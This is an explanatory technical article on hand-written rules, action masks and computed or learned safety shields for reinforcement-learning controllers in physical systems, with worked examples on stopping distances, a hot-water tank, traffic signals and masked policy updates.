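# Hand-written rules, action masks and safety shields for learned controllers in physical systems

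## What are a learned controller, a rule set, an action mask and a shield?

A learned controller is a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that maps the state of a physical system to a control action. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Engineers have applied it to driving, robotics and the cooling of buildings. Training alone does not guarantee that the controller stays safe, so engineers often restrict what it can do. The simplest restriction is a rule set, in which people write conditions that forbid certain actions in certain states, such as a lane change when another vehicle is close behind. Other restrictions are computed from a model of the system or derived from data. Researchers call these masks, shields and safety filters, but these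 terms overlap and their meanings vary.

### The control loop

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software. Sensors measure the process, a controller turns the measurements into a command, actuators such as valves, motors and brakes carry out the command, and the cycle repeats. The process has inertia, so the effects of a command unfold over time. A truck keeps rolling after the brakes engage, and a warm room takes time to cool. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) was motivated by data-centre cooling and allowed for this lag in its simulations by requiring an object to keep a small distance from every wall, which left room for evasive action.

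A learned controller can run only part of the control loop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes trials in commercial buildings, where a rule-based "Sequence of Operations" normally switches the chillers on and off and picks their setpoints. In the trials, the learned controller only recommended setpoints, and the existing low-level controllers tracked them. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) divides control of a simulated truck in a similar way. The learned controller picks one of eight tactical actions, such as a longer time gap or a lane change to the left, and conventional driving models execute it.

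The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve. The controller is learned because nobody knows beforehand how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

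The state contains everything that affects what happens next, which here means the water level, the position of the valve, and the seconds since it last moved. The actions are "open" and "close". A transition function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, one second with the valve open can raise the level by zero to two litres. After each transition the controller receives a reward, such as the negative of the energy used. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include the timer for the three-second rule to be expressed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

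### Why reward gives no safety guarantee

An unsafe state is one that the system must never reach, such as an overflowing tank or a collision. A learner that starts with a random policy has no way to avoid such states, and a penalty for reaching them does not help at first. Dalal and colleagues point out that the learner has to violate the constraint often enough for the penalty to propagate back to the actions that led to the violation. Violations in a simulator do no physical damage.

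Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint robot arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle, and varied only the penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because a collision merely started a new episode and the best strategy was to rush to the target. With 1,000 points, the arm stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but the arm collided half as often with the larger one. Pham and colleagues still think a good enough reward could reduce collisions over time, but they object that a real robot would keep colliding in the meantime.

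Even an optimal policy can allow rare disasters, because it maximises expected return. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1, a crash is worth −1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A short route that ends in a crash one time in a hundred is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A perfectly safe detour that takes three steps longer is worth 0.99³, or about 0.97, so the optimal policy takes the short route.

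Experiments show the same tendency. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone among buildings, with a 5 percent chance at each step that wind would push it off course. Without a restriction, the drone settled on the shortest and narrowest passage, where the risk of collision was relatively high. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) used a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava. An unrestricted learner reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Some of those falls may have been exploration, since the counts come from training and not from a finished policy.

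A larger penalty would reverse the result of the sum above, but only for dangers that the designer thought of and the learner met. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a hand-made reward can overlook details, and that learned policies struggle in states unlike those they were trained on, even when the reward is correct. Someone has to supply outside knowledge to keep a learner out of unsafe states from the first step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists the usual forms: a model of the dynamics, a predefined safe set, or an external supervisor.

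### Where a restriction comes from and how it acts

People can write that knowledge down, software can compute it from a model and a safety specification, or an algorithm can estimate it from data. The source does not determine how the restriction acts on the controller. An action mask works before the controller chooses, limiting it to the allowed actions. Action replacement and action projection work after the choice. Replacement swaps a forbidden action for an allowed one, while projection moves it to the nearest allowed one, which requires a measure of distance between actions. The term "mask" therefore describes how a restriction acts, while "shield" usually indicates where it came from.

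A computed shield and a hand-written rule can impose the same restriction. For the hot-water tank, the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed forbids opening the valve above a level of 93. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 2 litres per second, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. An engineer could work out the same limit by hand and write it into a rule set, but the rule would depend on the engineer's arithmetic, whereas the shield comes with a proof that holds in the model.

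A mask can also serve purposes other than safety. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a controller that may switch off an electrical load only a limited number of times. The mask permits "off" only when forecast consumption exceeds a threshold. This threshold rule is a sensible guess about when to use the limited switch-offs, and a wrong guess causes no physical harm.

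Researchers have tried every combination of a restriction's source and how it is applied. Among written restrictions, the mask by Pathare and colleagues blocks any lane change that would leave too small a gap to the vehicle ahead in either lane or to the one behind in the target lane. Pham and colleagues wrote limits on a robot's joints and projected each proposed movement onto the nearest movement within those limits. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a conventional backup controller replaces the learned action whenever a one-step forecast of a safety-critical quantity passes a preset threshold, though the forecast relies on a simplified model of the plant.

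Pranger and Könighofer offer a toolkit for computing restrictions. It calculates the risk of every action in every state of a model and masks the actions whose risk is above a limit. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes replacement, in which the shield replaces an action that lacks a safety proof with a fallback that has one. Kochdumper and colleagues, cited by Könighofer and colleagues, use projection and determine the allowed actions through reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the system could reach.

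Other restrictions are learned. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a Markov decision process from experience and lets the learner take the best action the estimate allows. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) simulates possible futures in a learned model and replaces the action if too many of them end badly. Dalal and colleagues train a network to predict how an action will change a quantity such as temperature, then shift the action just far enough to keep the predicted value within its limit.

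| Source | Mask | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Truck lane changes with too small a gap (Pathare and colleagues) | Backup controller beyond a threshold (*Learning When to Act*) | Robot joint limits (Pham and colleagues) |
| Computed | Risk limit for each action (Pranger and Könighofer) | Proven fallback action (*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*) | Safe set from reachability analysis (Kochdumper and colleagues) |
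| Learned | Actions that an estimated model admits (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*) | Alternative to an action with bad simulated futures (He and colleagues) | Smallest shift that keeps a predicted quantity within its limit (Dalal and colleagues) |

The columns overlap. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit hands its computed shield to the learning algorithm as a Boolean action mask, with a yes-or-no entry for each action. Another setting in the toolkit uses the same risk values to replace actions instead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for converting between masks and replacement schemes. A mask made from a replacement scheme allows exactly the choices that the scheme would leave unchanged. Converting a mask into a replacement scheme means keeping every choice the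 mask allows and adding a rule for what to substitute for the rest. Much the same is true of continuous actions. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) starts from a set of safe inputs for each state, lists masking and projection among the ways to stay inside it, and uses projection for simplicity.

Some designs fit more than one row. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), people write the model of the controller in a formal logic, with braking always permitted, and the runtime check follows from a proof about that model, so the restriction is both hand-written and proved. Other designs combine two ways of applying a restriction. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system that masks unsafe lane changes and, if no action is left, hands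 over to adaptive cruise control. Adaptive cruise control is then the fallback controller, a simple, trusted controller used when the learned one has no permitted action. In the chiller plants, the Sequence of Operations is the fallback controller.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Pathare and colleagues call their hand-written mask a "safety filter", a control-engineering term for any runtime mechanism that checks actions and changes unsafe ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reserves that term for mechanisms that change an action as little as possible, and uses "runtime assurance" for a monitor that switches to a trusted backup. In *BALLAST* (2026), on defending industrial control systems, "shield" and "mask" both refer to the same check, which rejects an action after the learner has sampled it.

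### How the word "shield" changed

The word "shield" comes from work on hardware designs too complex to verify in full. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain a lot of complex code for traffic flow, weather and pedestrians, but only a few properties are critical: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for an interval before green switches from one road to the other. From such properties an algorithm builds a small component, the shield, which engineers attach to the controller's output. The shield corrects a wrong output immediately and otherwise interferes as little as possible. In this original sense, a shield was by definition computed and proved correct, and its main advantage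 was that only this small component needed certifying.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. They placed the shield either before the learner, where it acts as a mask by supplying a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe ones. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a similar scheme with a theorem prover, and that older work on supervisory control had studied how a high-level controller may disable the actions of a lower one.

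All of this required a model, which is hard to write for a complicated plant. In 2021, He and colleagues introduced "latent shielding", which replaced the handcrafted model with a learned one and, as they acknowledged, gave up the formal guarantees of earlier shields. Later work has tried to recover some of those guarantees. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for statistical error in the learned model and obtains a guarantee that holds with high confidence. It also shows that shields built on single best estimates can violate safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as "formally or empirically constructed", which covers both formal shields, with a proof that is valid in their model, and learned shields, which rest on an estimate from data. A reader can therefore no longer assume that something called a shield comes with a proof.

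### Never, with bounded probability, on average

*Towards Safe World Models* objects to using one unqualified safety label for different kinds of guarantee. Three kinds are in use. The strictest is that the system never reaches an unsafe state, provided that it starts in a safe one and behaves as the model allows. A weaker guarantee limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, to 0.1 in an example by Heck and colleagues. The weakest limits only an average. A constrained policy is trained to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit, and it can meet that limit over many runs even if one of them ends in a collision.

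## When is a rule about the next action enough to keep a system safe?

A mask meant to keep a system out of unsafe states forever has to check one action at a time, although the harm from an action can come much later. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge and before anything abnormal has happened. A rule about the next action can be enough if it accounts for where the action could lead and whether the system could still avoid harm from there.

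### The recoverable set and the proof

The recoverable set contains every state from which some choice of actions can avoid unsafe states from then on, whatever the environment does. A car 10 metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second is not yet in an unsafe state, because it has not crashed, but it is outside the recoverable set because ordinary brakes cannot stop it in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) draws the same distinction between a "constraint set", the states that would be safe if the controller had no limits, and a smaller "safe set", the states that are safe within the limits of the real control system.

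A set of states is control invariant if, from each state in it, some action is sure to keep the system in the set. The recoverable set is the largest control invariant set that contains no unsafe state. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), a study of autonomous driving, treats it as the solution of a game between one player who picks the control inputs and another who picks the disturbances. The recoverable set then consists of the starting states from which the first player can stay safe against every disturbance.

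Let R be any set of states that contains no unsafe state. A mask keeps the system safe forever if it meets three conditions:

1. The system starts in R.
2. In every state in R, the mask allows only actions whose every possible outcome is also in R.
3. In every state in R, the mask allows at least one action.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in R. If it is in R at some step, the mask allows at least one action there, and the controller must choose an allowed one. Every possible outcome of that choice is in R, so the system is still in R at the next step. It therefore never leaves R, and since R contains no unsafe state, it never reaches one.

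In essence, Proposition 1 of Krasowski and colleagues uses a function that returns 1 for an action verified as safe in a given state and 0 otherwise. An action is verified if every state that could follow it meets the safety specification and has at least one verified action of its own. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

The proof assumes nothing about how the controller chooses actions, so an untrained controller that picks at random is as safe as a trained one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces during training. If every training episode starts inside the recoverable set and the filter keeps every possible outcome inside it, the system stays there throughout training.

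The three conditions are also necessary. If a mask keeps the system safe under every possible controller, then the set R of all states the system could reach under that mask meets all three. R contains the starting state and no unsafe state. It contains every outcome of every action allowed in its states, because those outcomes are also reachable. Each state in R has an allowed action, because the mask must leave the controller at least one action in every state the system can reach. This set exists even if the engineer who wrote the rules never worked it out.

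R can be smaller than the recoverable set. The guarantee is then just as strong, but the mask allows fewer actions. Engineers often accept this because the computation needed to find the largest set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes.

A filter can also avoid computing a large set by always keeping a backup plan. Before it allows an action, it looks for a sequence of later actions that would bring the system into a small set already known to be control invariant, such as the states in which the system is standing still. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it takes the next step of the last stored sequence, which is still valid. R is then the set of states from which a valid plan exists. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proves safety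 by this version of the induction and notes that slowing down is such a plan for many robots.

The guarantee also depends on the time horizon. Krasowski and colleagues state their proposition up to the end of an episode. If the episode is finite, its last state has to meet the specification, but no safe action needs to exist there. A simulated drive can therefore count as safe even if it ends one second before an unavoidable crash. A controller that runs indefinitely needs conditions that hold for all future time.

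### A car that needs 40 metres to stop

A car with speed v and braking rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that distance is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the car is heading towards a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set consists of the states in which the gap between them is at least v²/(2b).

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at b = 5 m/s², and follows the rule "brake fully when the gap is under 30 metres". Full braking over a distance d lowers the square of the speed by 2bd. After 30 metres the square of the speed is 20² − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s even though it obeyed the rule throughout. It left the recoverable set when the gap fell below its stopping distance of 40 metres, but the rule allowed every action until the gap fell below 30 metres.

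That calculation assumes the software checks the gap continuously, but in practice it checks once per control period, say every 0.5 seconds. If the gap is exactly 30 metres at one check, the rule does not yet apply, and the car may coast for another 10 metres before the next check. It then starts to brake with 20 metres left, the square of its speed falls to 400 − 200 = 200, and it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

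The correct rule follows from the condition that every allowed action must lead back into the recoverable set. After half a second of the action, the remaining gap must be at least the stopping distance at the new speed. With acceleration a and control period T, the car covers vT + ½aT² and reaches the speed v + aT. The gap it needs at the moment of the check is therefore

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

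| Action for 0.5 s | Distance covered | New speed | Stopping distance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10 − 0.625 = 9.375 m | 17.5 m/s | 17.5²/10 = 30.625 m | 40 m |
| Coast | 20 × 0.5 = 10 m | 20 m/s | 20²/10 = 40 m | 50 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 21²/10 = 44.1 m | 54.35 m |

If these are the only three actions, the mask allows all of them at 54.35 metres or more, rules out accelerating below that, and leaves only full braking below 50. The minimum gap for full braking is 40 metres, which is also the stopping distance, and the algebra shows that the two are equal at any speed. Every recoverable state therefore has at least one allowed action, which completes the proof. Nothing can go wrong between checks either, because the gap only shrinks during the half-second, so a car with room left at the end had room throughout.

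The thresholds in the table hold only at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s the car needs 90 metres to stop and a gap of 105 metres before it may coast. A rule that requires full braking below 50 metres, which is right at 20 m/s, would let the faster car hit the obstacle at 20 m/s. Using 105 metres for every speed up to 30 m/s would be safe, but it would make a car at 5 m/s brake 105 metres from an obstacle when it needs only 2.5 metres to stop. A rule that is both safe and permissive has to depend on the speed as well as the gap.

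On a real road the obstacle also moves. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, compute the safe distance behind another vehicle as (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a_max) + v_f · t_react, where v_f is the speed of the following vehicle, v_l that of the leading one, a_max the braking rate and t_react the reaction time. For a vehicle at 20 m/s behind a stationary leader, braking at 5 m/s² with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, this gives 50 metres, the same as the table gives for coasting. The paper uses 11.5 m/s² and 0.32 seconds. With those values, two vehicles at 30 m/s need a gap of only 9.6 metres, because the leader also takes some distance to stop. Subtracting the leader's braking distance is valid only if the following vehicle can brake as hard as the leader.

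Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use this formula in the reward, but their mask uses a more thorough check. A lane change takes two seconds and the car cannot abort it, so the check has to cover the whole manoeuvre. The software computes every position the surrounding vehicles could reach within their physical limits and the traffic rules, and rejects the manoeuvre if the car's path crosses any of them. It also adds full braking to the end of each planned path to check that the manoeuvre ends in a state from which the car can stay safe, though the car never carries out this braking.

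Other methods check a plan only against the most likely movements of other drivers. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff object that collisions still happen when a driver does something else. The induction fails for these methods because it requires every possible outcome to stay in R. It also requires the mask to cover the whole command. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* describes a system that masks lane changes according to traffic rules but leaves speed control unmasked. Such a mask cannot by itself prevent the car from running into the vehicle ahead, however good its lane-change rules are.

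### Hazards that come with the action itself

Some hazards need no such calculation. Showing green to two conflicting streams of traffic is dangerous at once, whatever the signals showed before. The engineer can list the forbidden combinations in advance, and the list never changes. The rule is simple enough for separate hardware to enforce. According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from an American regional council, every intersection has a conflict monitor that overrides the controller and sets all the signals flashing if it detects an unsafe condition.

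Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built such a table into a learned controller for a simulated junction in the German town of Lemgo. The junction has four signals for vehicles and two for pedestrians. Six signals that are each red or green could show 64 combinations, but the controller can only choose among eight phases, each a fixed combination that traffic engineers consider acceptable, so it cannot select a forbidden one. A phase may still contain partly conflicting flows, and the guarantee covers only the conflicts listed in the table.

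When a traffic-light controller changes phase, cars and pedestrians are still crossing. Before switching from green for west and east to green for north and south, the junction must show red to everyone for a few seconds. A green phase for pedestrians must last at least 10 seconds. Müller and Sabatelli's action mask therefore records past phases and their durations, and allows a change only when the required time has passed.

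Fixed times are enough here because traffic engineers can work out the worst case beforehand from the permitted speed, the kinds of road user and the layout of the junction, so the mask does not need a measurement of the last car's speed. The drawback is a few seconds of red at each change, which is far easier to accept than a car that brakes 105 metres too early.

The recoverable set explains the difference between the junction and the car. Harm is immediate if every state outside the unsafe set has an action that is certain to keep the system outside it. The recoverable set then contains every state that is not unsafe, and the rule "never step into an unsafe state" is enough. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a point on a line that moves from x to x + a and must never fall below zero. The exact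 rule is that a must be at least −x. The rule they print, which they describe as highly simplified, forbids only steps below −1 when x is less than 1. Taken literally, it would let a point at 0.5 take a step of −0.8 and end at −0.3.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a robot that turns by a chosen angle, moves by a chosen distance and carries no momentum into the next step. Rules that prevent a collision in the next step are enough for such a robot, as long as it sees every obstacle. For the car at 20 m/s, the same kind of rule would forbid coasting only when the gap was 10 metres or less. Even with full braking, the car would then hit the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

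Rules are easy to write where harm is immediate and hard to write where the system has inertia or delay. Inertia and delay shrink the recoverable set and make its boundary depend on what is already under way, such as the speed of a car, the heat stored in a building or the time left on a valve. Whoever writes the rules must identify these quantities and work out how they combine. If the car's brakes responded half a second after the command, it would need 50 metres to stop instead of 40, and 60 metres of clear road instead of 50 before it could safely coast, so an engineer who measured the brakes correctly but overlooked the delay would write a rule that fails.

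### Rules that leave no action

Two sensible rules can together forbid every action. Suppose an engineer writes two rules for the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues. The first forbids an open valve if the level could reach 100 litres in the next second. The second requires each valve setting to last at least three seconds. When the tank holds 97 litres, the level rule allows the controller to open the valve, because at most 2 litres can flow in during the next second. If the controller does so and the level reaches 99 litres, the level rule forbids leaving the valve open and the three-second rule forbids closing it.

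The valve has to be either open or closed, so the system must now break one of the rules. The proof requires at least one allowed action in every state, and this state has none. The proof therefore no longer covers what the software does next, and the tank may overflow.

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed avoids the conflict by acting earlier, with its 93-litre limit on opening the valve. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until there are 4 litres, so three seconds of the fastest outflow leave at least 1 litre. Both thresholds follow from how the original rules interact, although neither appears in them.

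Kim and colleagues measured how often such conflicts occur. Their robot had to obey rules against collisions and a rule against going round in circles, which barred it from repeating a recent action in the same place. The software compared positions and actions by sorting them into the cells of a grid. With a coarse grid, each remembered action blocks a large share of the possible actions, and a longer memory blocks more. In a tight corner, where the collision rules already forbid most movements, the rule against repetition can forbid the rest. With the coarsest grid, the robot ran out of allowed actions in 336 of 500 test episodes when it remembered 100 steps, and in 31 when it remembered only one.

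The finest grid caused no conflict in any of the 500 episodes, even with a memory of 100 steps, but a formal check found that this version of the rules also had situations with no allowed action. Tests alone could hardly have ruled these out, because even if the episodes were a fair sample of real use, 500 runs without a conflict would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that conflicts occur in fewer than about 0.6 percent of episodes.

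The rule against repetition was there for efficiency, since a robot that goes in circles wastes time and energy. Müller and Sabatelli likewise added rules for drivers' comfort. These prevent the signals from turning red for west and east and then going straight back to green for the same directions, which might be efficient but would irritate drivers waiting on the other roads. A phase is available only if both the safety mask and the comfort mask allow it. Even if each mask always allows some phase, there may be no phase that both allow. Rules unrelated to safety can therefore void a safety guarantee, so the engineer has to check the masks together.

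When the software finds no allowed action, it still has to send a command. Krasowski and colleagues note that "taking no action" is usually an action too, typically a command of zero. For the car, zero means coasting, which is wrong when the gap is short. At the junction, though, the controller can safely wait with every light red. Kim and colleagues warn that complex and changing environments do not always have a safe default like this.

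Designers therefore add a fallback controller. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff acknowledge that safety "is no longer guaranteed" if their check rejects every action, so they keep a verified adaptive cruise control ready that can stay safe indefinitely. It restores the guarantee because its own proof covers the states in which it takes over. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses risks that cannot be eliminated, and its shield chooses the safest available action when none is safe enough. This limits the damage but does not restore the original guarantee. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests braking or landing when a system has left its recoverable set. For the car at 20 m/s with 30 metres to go, full braking is the best action left, but the car still collides at 10 m/s.

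## How does an action mask act on the learner, and what does it cost?

A correct mask keeps the system safe whichever allowed action the controller chooses, but it also changes how the controller learns. The learner gets no data on the results of forbidden actions, and the training algorithm has to account for that. Masking also takes computing time and can lower the reward, and the trained controller may be unsafe without the mask. Replacement and projection have similar drawbacks, in different proportions.

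### Masking a list of actions

When a controller picks from a fixed list of actions, its neural network usually gives each action a score, called a logit. The software takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which turns the scores into probabilities. A mask steps in before this calculation and sets the logit of every forbidden action to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so forbidden actions get probability zero, and dividing by the smaller sum scales up the rest until they add to 1. If φ(s, a) is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked policy is

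π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s), with the sum over the allowed actions a′.

When the car from the stopping-distance example is driving at 20 m/s and is 46 metres from the obstacle, the mask allows full braking but not coasting or accelerating. It also allows gentle braking at 2.5 m/s², which needs about 45 metres by the same formula.

| Action | Logit | Probability without mask | Masked logit | Probability with mask |
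|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gentle braking | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Coast | 1.39 | 0.40 | −∞ | 0 |
| Accelerate | 1.10 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0 |

Gentle braking was twice as likely as full braking before the mask and still is afterwards.

The training update must use the masked probabilities too. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the logits in proportion to the advantage of the chosen action, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average. The chosen action's logit moves by the advantage times (1 − its probability), and every other logit moves by minus the advantage times its own probability. Suppose the car brakes gently and the advantage is 3. With the masked probabilities, the logit for gentle braking rises by 3 × (1 − 0.67) = 1, the logit for full braking falls by 1, and the other two stay where they are. (The actual step is this amount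 times a small learning rate.)

With the unmasked probabilities, gentle braking would rise by 2.4, while full braking, coasting and accelerating would fall by 0.3, 1.2 and 0.9. That update is wrong because it lowers coasting and accelerating as if the learner could have chosen them. Huang and Ontañón (2022) justified the masked update theoretically in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. The masked update is a true policy gradient because the mask is a differentiable, state-dependent step in computing the probabilities.

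Q-learning estimates values instead of probabilities. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Krasowski and colleagues restrict this maximum to the allowed actions. Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 and arrives in the state above, where the estimates are 3 for full braking, 5 for gentle braking, 9 for coasting and 7 for accelerating. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A maximum over all four actions would give 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, a return the car can never obtain because the mask blocks coasting. The estimate of 9 would also stay uncorrected, because the car could never coast in that state and observe the result.

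Masks can speed up learning because the learner wastes no trials on forbidden actions. Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalizing invalid actions in a real-time strategy game. Masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, but the penalized learner sometimes struggled to find even its first reward.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues identified one reason learners do badly without a mask. An update that makes an invalid action less likely in one state also makes it less likely in states the learner has not yet visited, because the network represents these states similarly. The action may be valid in the unvisited states, but its probability can shrink exponentially before the learner reaches them. The usual remedy, a bonus for keeping choices random, does not help in states the learner has not visited.

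These results come from games, where the rules state exactly which actions are valid. In a physical system, the software has to work that out at every step. If it checks a list of actions one by one, the computing time grows in proportion to the length of the list. Replacing unsafe actions using a fallback controller can take less computing time, since it needs only one action known to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues add that if only one or a few actions can be verified in time, the learner has too little to explore and may never find the good actions.

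### Masks for continuous actions

A throttle or rotor can be set to any value in a range, so there is no list of logits to mask. The network typically outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution instead. The sum in the masking formula then becomes an integral over the allowed set, and this integral usually has no simple formula. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a ready-made implementation of masking, supports only discrete actions.

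An engineer can divide a continuous action range into a few steps and apply the mask to those, but this makes control less precise. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study by Wang in which a controller with a discrete mask did worse at reaching the goal than one with continuous projection, possibly because the masked controller had only three actions.

Krasowski and colleagues proposed the first mask for continuous actions, which scales the whole range down to fit the allowed part. If a motor command can lie between −1 and 1 but only −0.4 to 0.4 is allowed, the software multiplies every command by 0.4, so 0.5 becomes 0.2. With several commands, the allowed set must be a box, meaning that each command has its own separate range, and the box must have the same centre as the full range.

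Real limits often apply to combinations of commands. A drone that flies in a vertical plane climbs according to the sum of its two rotor thrusts and rotates according to their difference. The allowed combinations form a slanted shape that no box fits well. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, tried to calculate allowed boxes for such a drone, but often no solution existed. They developed three masks that work with convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points.

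The **ray mask** draws a line from the centre c of the allowed set through the proposed action a and shrinks the distance along it:

a_r = c + (λ_r / λ) · (a − c),

where λ_r is the distance from c to the edge of the allowed set in that direction and λ the distance to the edge of the full range. If λ_r is 0.5 and λ is 2, an action 1 unit from the centre moves to 0.25 units. The mask moves allowed actions as well as forbidden ones, so no two proposals end up at the same point. The scaling does not depend on the network's parameters, so the standard policy gradient remains correct.

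The **generator mask** requires the allowed set to be a zonotope, which is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The learner picks these numbers instead of the commands themselves, and every choice gives an allowed action. For the drone, one direction could be (1, 1), which changes both thrusts together, and the other (0.2, −0.2), which changes their difference. With the centre at (0, 0), choosing 0.5 and −1 gives 0.5 × (1, 1) − (0.2, −0.2) = (0.3, 0.7). A complicated shape needs many directions, so the learner may have to set more numbers than the machine has commands.

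The **distributional mask** is the closest to discrete masking. It sets the probability density to zero outside the allowed set and rescales the rest. The software draws an action by taking a random walk inside the set, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of commands. Stolz and colleagues also had to treat the rescaling factor as a constant in the gradient, so the update is approximate.

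They tested the masks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. In the first task, a point has to reach a goal behind an obstacle. In the second and third, a drone has to hold steady, first in two dimensions and then in three. In the fourth, a two-legged robot has to walk under a limit on total motor power, which represents a battery's capacity. The table gives the average return of the trained controllers (higher is better).

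| Task | Share of actions allowed | No restriction | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D drone | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D drone | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | about 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not run |

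The masks beat unrestricted PPO on every task. The comparison on the walking robot favors the masks, because an episode ended as soon as the robot broke the power limit, and more than 92 percent of possible actions broke it. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, unrestricted PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, though it almost always used forbidden actions.

The masks did clearly better than replacement on the first and last tasks and about as well on the drones. Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masking has the advantage when the allowed share of actions is not too small. The walking robot does not fit this pattern, since it had the smallest allowed share and one of the largest gaps between masking and replacement.

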